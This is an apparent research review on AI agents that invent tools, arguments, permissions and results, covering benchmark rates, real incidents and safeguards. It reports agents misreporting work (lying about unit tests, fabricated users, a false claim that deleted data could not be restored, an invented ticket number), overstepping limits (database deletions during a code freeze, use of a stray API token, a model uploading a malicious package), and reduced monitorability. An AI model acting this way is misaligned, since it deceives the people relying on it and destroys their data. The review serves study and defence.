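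Telling a model to stop doesn't always work. Yin and colleagues told their tool-trained reasoning model not to use any tool it hadn't been given. Its hallucination rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.5% when it had no tools, and from 100% to 98.9% when it had an irrelevant one. But *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no hallucinated answers in a 50-question test when instructed to decline if they lacked evidence, though they also declined 10% of the time on questions they could have answered. The tasks and models were too different to say why the instruction worked in one study and not the other.

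The clearest evidence that instructions affect guessing comes from a 2026 experiment in which Kalai and colleagues told models how much credit they would get for declining to answer. The models declined more often as that credit rose. With scoring equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The questions were the same, so the instructions caused the improvement. The effect was limited, though. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

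None of these experiments isolates the pressure to finish a task, so its effect remains a conjecture. Kaynar and colleagues found early fabrication, which gives little support to the idea that such pressure builds up over a run. A direct test would keep the task and the missing tool the same, and vary only whether the instructions told the agent to finish.

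## How often do agents invent tools, inputs and results?

Agents rarely call tools that don't exist, but they much more often report results that no tool returned. Published rates range from zero to 100%, partly because the studies count different things. An invented tool name is the easiest error to notice because software can reject it automatically. A wrong value in a well-formed answer, or a decision based on something that never happened, may produce no warning.

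### Invented tools

The program that runs an agent can detect an invented tool by checking its name against the list of tools the program offers. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Akash and Gupta reported how often models call invented tools. They used the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a standard test of tool use, to compare five Anthropic models of the 4.x generation with six sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models.

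The Anthropic models invented no tools in 2,599 calls. The true rate could still be above zero, and the researchers give 0.115% as its 95% upper bound. At that rate, a run of 2,599 calls with no invented tools would happen about one time in twenty.

Qwen3's rate of invented tools rose from 0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.87% at 14 billion, then fell back to 0% at 32 billion. In the pooled comparison, the Qwen3 models invented only fourteen tools in 973 calls, so one or two more could noticeably change the rate for a single size.

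All fourteen errors were easy to fix. Akash and Gupta added a program that checked each call against the tool list and answered any unknown name with a structured "tool not found" message. With this check, the Qwen3 models had no such errors in 945 calls. In a further test on the 8-billion-parameter model, the message worked just as well when it left out the list of real tools.

Yin and colleagues' much higher rates, up to 100%, are compatible with these results. Every request in their tests needed a tool that the model lacked, and they also counted answers in which a model only claimed to have used that tool.

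### Invented arguments and permissions

Arguments are harder to check than tool names because a program may accept arguments that its description doesn't mention. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) used six tools designed with such hidden options. The file tool, for example, had `delete`, `recursive` and `sudo`, the last of which normally gives a command an administrator's powers. The models saw only the basic arguments and were then asked to do things those arguments didn't cover, such as deleting all the log files in a folder.

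The study tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It tested each model on six tools, with four wordings of the request and two sets of standing instructions, for 768 cases in total. One set of instructions told the model to "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway" if the task needed an undocumented capability. The other told the model to use only documented arguments and to inform the user if those weren't enough.

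The models used a risky hidden option in six of 768 cases (0.78%). The rate was 0.93% with the permissive instructions and 0.60% with the strict ones, a difference of only one or two cases. The count includes only dangerous guesses that the tool would have accepted. The researchers put guesses at options that didn't exist in a separate category, so the rate for all invented arguments could be higher.

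False claims about permissions seemed far more common. Alam and colleagues found that in 65.95% of cases, the model's text claimed or implied a privilege the model didn't have. One user asked Llama-3.1-8B to run code outside its sandbox, the restricted area that limits what a program can reach. The model sent an ordinary call containing only the code, with nothing to make it run outside the sandbox, then wrote that it would.

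This second figure is less reliable than the first. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "outside the sandbox", and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers that contained them. The judge agreed well with human labels on 100 cases, but the users' requests contained some of the same phrases. The rate for the code tool was 100% across all sixteen models and both sets of instructions, which suggests the judge may have counted some models for repeating the user's words. The tools also weren't connected to working software, so the study measured what models tried or claimed to do.

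How much a developer tells the model about a tool also affects how often it guesses. In Gurram's tests, the prompt named the tools but didn't list their arguments, and agents guessed names such as `duration` when the calendar tool expected `duration_minutes`. The tools rejected these wrong names, so the mistakes at least showed up in the record. When Gurram reran GPT-4o-mini with the argument lists included, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

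### Results that no tool returned

Sethi and colleagues measured how often a model states a value after a tool fails to supply one. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional records, such as a bank account's balance or a product's stock level. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The main results cover the 688 questions that asked for a value within the tool's stated purpose.

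Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly 14.1% of the time when instructed to base its answer on the tool's value, and 10.2% of the time without that instruction. An answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's result couldn't support, or if it gave a false reason for declining, such as a made-up policy. With the instruction, nearly all the dishonest answers stated unsupported values.

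The rate varied greatly with the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A "redacted" placeholder instead of the value | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error | 0.0% |
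| A timeout | 0.0% |

Some of these answers contained no invented data. The researchers also counted an answer as fabrication if a tool returned the corrupted balance "#Zx!!" and the model repeated it to the user without a warning. Such an answer would pass a simple provenance check, because the value came from the tool.

The same model was also dishonest when given the standard prompts of popular agent frameworks, which are software packages for building agents. Its dishonesty rate was 24.7% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. The researchers tested the CrewAI and LlamaIndex prompts with a simpler procedure and different questions, so these figures are only roughly comparable. They also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions on what the model should do when a tool fails.

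Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family, judged all the answers. In a check of 30 answers, it agreed with one person's labels 94.4% of the time on questions within the tool's purpose. That agreement is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out bias in the judge.

Kaynar and colleagues found similar rates in 30 longer tasks, which required two to seven tool calls. Of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 17.3% ended in a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact. The rate was 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

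Task completion scores would miss much of the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, which reached the right answer at similar rates (62.9% and 67.6% of runs). When they failed, DeepSeek-V4 usually reported the problem or gave no result, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often gave a false answer.

To see what triggers fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The tool's output must therefore have caused most of the difference.

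Kaynar and colleagues also ran the agents without written reasoning, and the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Writing out its reasoning may give an agent a chance to notice that data is incomplete. This can be consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that training a model to reason made it invent tools more often, because some kinds of reasoning training may make an agent more likely to use a tool. Kaynar and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their result concerns only the effect of writing out reasoning.

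### Results of calls that never ran

An agent can also report a result without calling a tool. Gurram, whose study first appeared in April 2026, looked for such reports in runs by thirteen models. A fixed rule marked a run as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer stated a result or a completed action.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B had no such runs. The rate was 11.0% for GPT-4.1-mini, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge found, so the true rates are probably higher. The rates also depend partly on the program that ran the agents, which could end a run before a tool call took place.

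Some common ways of scoring agents miss this error. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of the ordinary runs that Gurram could check. A simple text comparison still marked 63.4% of its answers correct, because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the calls and values against what the tools would have returned, only 5.6% were correct.

Human annotators also missed invented results. Three annotators labelled 100 runs, and their majority verdict differed from that of Gurram's checking program on 18 of the 85 runs the program could score. In eight of those 18, the agent had run no tool but had described a plausible result. Like the language models that graded Gurram's runs, the annotators were given only a description of each task, not the correct values.

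The simulated tools don't seem to explain the fabrication. In a smaller test, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search. They fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tasks differed from those in the main study, so this test supports the main study's rates only indirectly.

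Gurram has withdrawn several claims from the first two versions of this work, including an estimate that errors spread through a run with a probability of about 0.62. The original scoring method did not measure the spread of errors correctly.

### Values that change in the write-up

Even when a tool returns the right data, the model may change it while presenting it to the user. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang tested this in an AI travel agent, already in commercial use, that presented lists of flights from a search tool. Hoang compared each field of the agent's output with a saved copy of the original data, running 50 queries in each of four conditions for a total of 200 trials.

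In three of the conditions, the model wrote the list itself, as a Markdown table, as JSON text, or through a built-in option that makes the output follow a fixed structure. In each condition, 11% to 13% of the cells were wrong. Errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. A shortened airline name may do no harm, but a wrong departure time can make someone miss a flight.

Requiring a structure therefore did little, on average, to keep the values correct. It mattered more for the longest flight lists, where one format dropped rows without warning and another stopped partway through. Only the built-in option completed these lists, and it took one and a half times as long.

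In the fourth condition, the software sent the search results directly to the user's screen alongside the model's text. All the values were correct because the model never rewrote them. This worked for displaying flights, but an agent that books a flight still has to put some values into a tool call. Hoang tested only the write-up, so the study doesn't show how often a changed value would have led to a wrong booking.

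### Decisions inside a task

Some hallucinated actions contain no suspicious value. For example, an agent may press a real button because it wrongly believes an earlier step succeeded. Zhang and colleagues built MIRAGE-Bench in 2025 to test such decisions. It covers the three kinds of unfaithfulness they distinguish. An agent may go against its task instructions, for example by acting on a wish the user never expressed. It may disregard the interaction history by ignoring the result of an earlier attempt. It may also disregard its current observations by clicking a button that isn't on the screen.

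The researchers studied failures in existing agent tests and identified six situations that often led to them. These were questions outside the agent's task, screens that did not change as expected, impossible goals, unclear instructions, histories full of repeated or failed steps, and distracting pop-ups. The tests covered websites, office work, programming, desktop software and customer service.

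Agents don't behave the same way each time, so rerunning a task may not reproduce an error. Zhang and colleagues instead froze the agent's record just before the point where it might go wrong and asked each model for the next action. Another language model then judged whether the action fitted the record, using instructions written for that type of situation.

This method allows a fair comparison because every model faces the same decision. It can't measure how often that decision arises in ordinary work, since the researchers chose moments that had caused trouble. It also stops after one action, so it doesn't count corrections an agent would have made on the next step. Even the best models tested hallucinated, and the gap between open and commercial models was smaller than expected.

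The researchers cite a failure from earlier work in which an agent on a programming task included a package that didn't exist to force a bug fix through. Invented package names have been measured separately, because anyone can check a name against a registry.

### Finding the faulty step afterwards

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find the step where an agent's error began. They collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps per run. People marked 443 of the runs as hallucinated and identified the responsible step in each, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right final answer.

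The best of thirteen models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the correct step in 41.1% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 32.7%, and random guessing would have done so in 8.7%. Longer runs were harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% in runs of up to five steps to 23.9% in runs of eleven or more.

Errors in using tools were the hardest to find. They included leaving out a necessary call, filling in a wrong argument and calling an irrelevant tool. The study's summary reports 11.6% accuracy on these errors, which the detailed results show is the average of five commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 19.4%. GPT-5 scored 4.9%, less than the 7.2% expected from guessing. A missing call may be especially hard to find because it leaves no entry in the record.

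These results probably make the task look harder than it usually is. Before the annotation, Liu and colleagues had four models examine every run and removed the runs on which all four agreed, which took out the easiest cases. But the task is also difficult for people. The annotators initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% on which step was responsible.

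*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) sets models a similar task. In one example, a user wants a flight from London to Paris, but the agent searches for flights to Berlin and presents the result as a flight to Paris. Correcting the city in the final answer would not help, because the flight still goes to Berlin. The agent has to search again with the right destination.

### What is known about newer models

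The rates above come from models that are no longer the most capable. The newest agents tested include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in Alam and colleagues' study, and DeepSeek-V4 in Kaynar and colleagues' November 2026 study. None of the rates cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

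Anthropic's own report on its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly older model, describes the model's hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. This system card suggests progress since the models in Alam and colleagues' study, but it concerns hallucination in general, not actions based on invented data.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned behaviour need not involve invented data, so the decrease is only weak evidence that the model invents less. OpenAI also reports in its system card that the model's "monitorability" has decreased since Sol, which could make invented steps harder to detect.

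A model that avoids one kind of invention may not avoid the others. The five Anthropic models in Akash and Gupta's study never invented a tool, but Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same generation, gave a wrong or unsupported answer in almost a fifth of Kaynar and colleagues' runs.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The studies that report rates differ in what they count, how they create the situation and who decides whether an error occurred:

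| Study | Error counted | Rate | Situation | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and Gupta | Invented tool | 0–1.87% of calls | Standard tool-use tasks | Comparison with the tool list |
| Alam and colleagues | Risky hidden argument | 0.78% of cases | Requests beyond the documented arguments | Comparison with the hidden options |
| Sethi and colleagues | Unsupported value or false reason for declining | 14.1% of answers | The tool always failed | A language model |
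| Kaynar and colleagues | Wrong or unsupported answer | 17.3% of runs | A planned tool fault | A language model that had the right answer |
| Gurram | Result without a tool call | 0–42.5% of runs | Simulated tasks in a program that encouraged the error | A fixed rule |
| Hoang | Changed or missing value | 11–13% of cells | A correct list of flights | Comparison with the original data |

A rate per call can't be compared directly with a rate per run. If an agent invents a tool in 1.87% of its calls and the errors are independent, about 17% of runs with ten calls will contain at least one invented tool. The figure for travel data is even harder to convert because it depends on how the errors are distributed. With 50 cells per table and 12% of cells wrong, almost every table will contain a wrong cell if the errors are spread at random, but most tables may have none if the errors come mainly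 from a few long lists with missing rows.

Tests that provoke an error measure only part of what a developer needs to know. Let g be the share of tool calls that leave a gap in the data, f the share of gaps that the model fills with something false, and h the share of other calls after which it does so anyway. The overall rate is then:

g × f + (1 − g) × h

Sethi and colleagues measured f, because their tool failed every time. If one real call in a hundred failed in the same way, and the model never invented anything after a successful call, a 14.1% rate would mean about one dishonest answer in 700 calls. An agent that depends on an unreliable website could give dishonest answers much more often. The studies in the table do not measure how often tools fail in everyday use.

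Even f depends on the mix of failures the researchers chose. The 14.1% is an average across eight types of failure that occurred equally often in the test. With the same model and instructions, a test with only timeouts would have given 0%, and one with only redacted values 45.3%.

The choice of judge can also change the measured rate. Gurram compared human labels with those of language-model judges in 17 combinations of model and prompt. Agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges are more consistent when they are given the right answer and asked a simple question. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, two models agreed on the exact type of failure in only 67% of a sample of runs, but they agreed on 94% when they only had to decide whether the answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

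## What harm has been documented outside the laboratory?

Published reports describe real losses caused by AI agents, including deleted databases and goods sold below cost, but few show that an invented value caused the harm. The clearest example is the made-up payment account in Project Vend. In the worst data losses, the agents ignored instructions or failed to check what a command would affect, and anything they made up was mostly a separate problem. None of the incidents below involves an agent changing an established retailer's live prices because of market data it made up. The closest real case to the kettle shop is Project Vend, in which an agent sold goods from a small fridge in Anthropic's office.

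### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices in the checkout system and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves, and the company also played the wholesaler without telling the model. Claudius's prices and messages to customers were real, but its email tool couldn't send real emails.

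Claudius made up the details of an account on the payment app Venmo and for a time told customers to send their money there. It also quoted prices without doing any research, mainly for tungsten cubes, which became popular after an employee asked for one as a joke. Anthropic reports that Claudius priced potentially high-margin items below cost. The shop lost money overall, and its steepest fall in value came after Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid.

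The made-up payment account was clearly the target of a hallucinated action. The cube prices are harder to classify, because a shop chooses its prices and they can't be false in the way an account number can. Claudius's quotes were a problem because they weren't based on what the cubes cost. Unlike the kettle agent, whose web page failed to load, Claudius had a working search tool and didn't use it.

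Unresearched prices were only one reason for the losses. Claudius gave discount codes to people who asked for them, let others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. A discount that large can turn a well-researched price into a loss. If a shop buys an item for $10 and marks it up 20% to $12, 25% off lowers the price to $9. Claudius also missed easy profits, as when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Anthropic does not say how much of the loss came from each cause.

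All these details come from Anthropic, which made the model. Anthropic had the agent's records and no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures. It did have a reason to present them as fixable, and it wrote in its report that many of them probably are.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase in which the business did much better. The company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the agent could always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It also had instructions to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Prices and promised delivery times went up, but both became more realistic. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London.

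Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes. That is plausible, because the checks supplied the information that the earlier quotes had lacked. But the model, tools and instructions changed during the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals, so the results can't show how much the checks alone achieved.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive, seems to have helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

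The two agents also made mistakes when they used real data. In one exchange, they were ready to promise an employee onions in January at a fixed price of $0.65 a pound, the midpoint of one supplier's price range. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent could change the app's code and its production database, which holds live data. Lemkin had tried to impose a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code.

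According to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), Lemkin said that the agent made up 4,000 users, fabricated reports and lied about the results of unit tests, which check small parts of a program. The agent also deleted the production database. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, the agent wrongly said the earlier data could not be restored, which delayed recovery.

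Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts and a video. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised, called the incident "unacceptable" and promised to reimburse Lemkin and investigate. His response supports the claim that the agent deleted the database, but it doesn't confirm everything Lemkin said about invented data.

The invented users probably didn't cause the deletion. According to the Cybernews headline, the tool lied "to cover its tracks", which suggests that the deletion came first. But in TechTarget's timeline, Lemkin was already complaining on 17 July about fake data and fake reports that hid bugs, and he described the deletion only in later posts. Neither account links the deletion to an invented value. The agent was able to delete live data, and it did so during a freeze.

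The agent's false claim about restoring the data did more direct harm. If Lemkin delayed a recovery because he believed it, the claim prolonged damage it had not caused.

The harm done by the 4,000 fictional users is harder to establish. Developers often test an unfinished app with made-up records, which become dangerous when somebody mistakes them for real customers or mixes them with real data. Cybernews reports that the agent used fake data to conceal bugs, which would have misled Lemkin about whether his app worked, but it doesn't report any customer or business decision that relied on the fictional users.

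### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) relays Crane's account. The agent found an API token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its work. It used the token to delete a live database volume and its backups at Railway, the company that hosted them. The deletion affected rental businesses that relied on PocketOS for reservations, payments, customer profiles and vehicle tracking.

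The agent had not checked its assumption about what its command would affect. This puts the case at the edge of the definition of a hallucinated action, because the token and the deleted volume were both real, and the unsupported part was the agent's belief about how far the command would reach. A provenance check on the values in the command might therefore have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues' wider definition could include the case, since it covers any action that doesn't fit the agent's instructions or what it has observed.

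The agent's assumption seems to have been one cause of the loss, but it was not enough on its own. Somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the same deletion could remove the backups. A correct guess would have avoided the damage that day, but the token would still have been there the next time the agent guessed wrong.

Similar accidents have happened with newer models. In early August 2026, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 unrestricted access to a live database, and a command meant for a disposable test database reached the live one. The AI Incident Database also lists two reported deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of most of the files in a startup founder's home directory and one of an engineer's production database during local testing. These cases show that agents continue to make destructive writes, but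 not that hallucination is the reason, because an agent can hit the wrong database without inventing anything, for example if a settings file still contains the live database's address.

### Cases with a different cause

Agents can also do damage by losing information they once had. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from a professional body for accountants, describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, and it had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction, and it deleted her emails until she shut down her computer. Nothing in her account suggests that the agent made up an email or a request to delete one.

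In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several outages within a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that linked four serious incidents to the company's use of AI. One outage blocked checkout, account access and pricing for six hours, according to Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

Amazon disputes the Financial Times account. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread so widely. Amazon doesn't say which outage this was, so we can't tell whether the tool contributed to the six-hour one.

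If Amazon's account is right, a person made the harmful change, and the bad advice began with a real but outdated document. The word "inferred" leaves open whether the tool added something that wasn't in the wiki. Comparing the advice with the wiki's text would show whether it did.

The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap raised the price of a 48-roll subscription from $66 to $69.50, but an email told one customer that $69.50 was the new price for 24 rolls. That would have more than doubled the price per roll, when the real increase was about 5%. The customer questioned it, and the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company later corrected the mistake and switched the agent off. The agent didn't invent the price, which came from the company's email, and Mitchell doesn't report that the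 error changed what anyone paid. The harm was false reassurance to a customer who had rightly questioned the email.

Anthropic has reported that its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI.

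The false statement about a simulation came from the people running the test, not the model. It also doesn't fully explain the model's conduct. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing the setting was real. When Anthropic then edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

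### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

After an accident, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did. Lemkin said that Replit's agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". When Crane asked the PocketOS agent about the deletion, it replied that it had "violated every principle I was given". A language model produces these apparent confessions the way it produces its other text, by continuing the conversation so far. When a question implies guilt, a confession is a likely continuation whether or not it is true.

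Mitchell describes how Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos, spent days in April 2026 asking Meta's support agent to pass his problem to a person. The agent said it was doing so and gave him a case number. When Bennett asked whether it had deliberately misled him by claiming to have created a ticket, it answered "Yeah, kinda" and said it had made the number up. Mitchell takes this as proof that the ticket was fake. It may well have been, but Mitchell doesn't cite any check of Meta's records, and the agent could have made up the confession too, especially since Bennett's question already contained the whole accusation.

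The PocketOS agent's explanation has a different weakness. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume at a hosting company isn't a git command, so the rule doesn't clearly cover what the agent did, though whoever wrote it may have meant it more broadly. Even if the rule did apply, quoting it afterwards doesn't show that it played any part in the agent's decision.

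Project Vend provides the strongest evidence, because Anthropic could check the claims of the agent, Claudius. On 31 March 2025, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed, and when a real employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

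Claudius then told employees that somebody had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. According to its notes, it learned this at a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, but no such meeting took place. Claudius had explained one set of invented events with another, and anyone who relied on its notes would have found written support for the explanation.

An agent's account can still help investigators decide where to look. For example, they can compare the rule that the PocketOS agent quoted with its actual instructions. Logs of tool calls and results are better evidence of what an agent did. To find out why it did it, investigators can change one part of the record and run the model again, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

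### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

A rate requires both the number of harmful actions and the number of actions in total, and incident reports provide neither. Let N be the number of writes that agents make, q the share that cause harm because of an invented value, and d the share of those harmful writes that become public. The expected number of reports is then:

N × q × d

Published cases don't show how often agents cause harm unless we know what share of harmful cases gets published. If agents make ten million writes and ten harmful cases become public, it could be that one write in 100,000 caused harm and a tenth of the cases were published, or that one in 1,000 did, a rate a hundred times higher, and only a thousandth were published. If the number of reports doubles, the agents may have become less reliable, but people may also be using them twice as much or journalists may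 be paying more attention.

The share that becomes public also depends on the kind of error. A deleted database stops a business at once, while a price that is slightly too low may look like an ordinary discount. Who suffers the loss matters too. A shopkeeper who loses $42 on kettles is unlikely to make the news, even if he finds out why. Lemkin, by contrast, founded a software business with a public following, Bennett's YouTube channel has more than 140,000 followers, and Yue works on AI safety at a large technology company.

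Counting entries in an incident database doesn't solve these problems. The AI Incident Database groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first reported incident, which means many similar failures may add only one to the count. Its editors can also split a single announcement, as they did when they made three entries from the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. The entry for one of them (AI Incident Database, 2026) uses the disclosure date as the incident date, so a monthly chart of such entries would partly show when companies published their reports.

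Databases can also record misleading causes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news. In the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, an AI-generated summary reports losses of more than $1,000 from Project Vend and attributes them to users who manipulated the agents. Users did manipulate them, especially in the later trials in newsrooms. But the summary omits the invented payment account and the prices quoted without research, so a researcher who searched such summaries for hallucinations could miss the case.

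## What stops an invented value from being acted on?

Developers can check a tool call's format, set limits on its values, trace where those values came from and ask a person to approve the call. They can also restrict what an agent may do and make its writes reversible. No single safeguard stops every invented value, and the stricter ones also block correct calls.

How much a safeguard helps the kettle shop depends on which price the agent invents. A rule against selling below the $28 cost stops the price of $26.95. But if the agent invents a rival price of $33, it sets the shop's price at $32.34, which the rule allows. The shop then earns $7.66 less per sale than at its old price of $40. If the rival really charges $38, the right price is $37.24, so $4.90 of that loss comes from the invented price.

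| Safeguard | Price of $26.95 | Price of $32.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type check | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Rule against selling below cost | Blocks it | Lets it through |
| Provenance check | Blocks it if the checker finds no source for the rival's price | Blocks it on the same condition |
| Human approval | A reviewer who knows the cost may notice | A reviewer may notice if the request shows that the rival's price has no source |
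| Read-only access | Blocks it, along with every correct price change | Blocks it, along with every correct price change |
| Undo | Restores the old price but not the completed sales | Restores the old price but not the completed sales |

### Training a model to ask

The earliest safeguard works before the model has written a tool call that could be checked. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced Relign, a training method that teaches a model to put off a call, ask the user for missing information or switch tools. They first trained models on 10,000 example tasks. They had removed information that the tool needed from 3,000 of these, and had replaced the right tool with an unsuitable one in another 3,000. The models then learned from pairs of responses, in which a correct call ranked above asking or switching, which in turn ranked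 above a hallucinated call.

In tests on 958 tasks, 610 of which lacked either necessary information or a suitable tool, Relign cut the tool hallucination rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.8% to 14.6%. This rate covers unsuitable tools, repeated calls and malformed calls as well as made-up arguments. Results also improved on the ordinary tasks, so the model had not simply stopped acting. GPT-4o judged both the training examples and the test results, so the models may partly have learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o rates highly.

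Gains like these can disappear when the tools change. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Relign and four other methods on two models. They ran about 1,000 tasks in six configurations. One used the original tools, and the others changed the correct tool's name, description or arguments, or added similar-looking tools.

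Let H(m, c) be the hallucination rate with method m in configuration c, and H̄(m) its average over all configurations. A method shows hallucination escape if:

- H(m, c) is lower than the original model's rate in at least one configuration,
- H(m, c) is higher than the original model's rate in at least one other, and
- H̄(m) is at least as high as the original model's average.

All five methods met this definition. With Relign, Llama's rate fell from 22.7% to 14.6% on the original tools, but rose from 50.4% to 55.2% when an equivalent tool had a different name. Llama's average rate over all six configurations rose from 41.4% to 42.4%. Across all the methods, the rate fell by 8.0 points on the original tools and rose by an average of 2.7 points in the other five configurations. The study reports this rise as 13.5 points because it adds the five configurations together.

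Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the models' preferences for particular tools. Even without a list of tools, a model tends to name the same one each time, and the five methods strengthened these preferences. When the researchers removed the part of one method that matched the model's preferences, the escape disappeared and most of the improvement remained. This is good evidence that this part caused the escape in that method.

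A remedy called EscapeGuard looks inside the model for signs that its preferences conflict with the current tools, then strengthens its attention to the tools' descriptions. This cut the average rate from 41.4% to 17.2% in Llama and from 38.7% to 15.6% in a Qwen model. EscapeGuard adds only 4% to 6% to response time, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

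EscapeGuard would do little for the kettle shop, because it reduced errors in argument values by only 0.6 to 0.9 points. Hallucination escape is also weak evidence against using Relign there. Every task in the six configurations had a valid solution, so none of the tasks tested whether a model asks for help when a price is missing.

### Format checks

A format check confirms that the tool exists and that the call includes every required argument, each of the right type. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that invented tool calls fell from about 8% to under 1% when developers listed the valid tools in the instructions, rejected unknown names and trained the model to recover from the rejection. The figures don't show how much each measure contributed.

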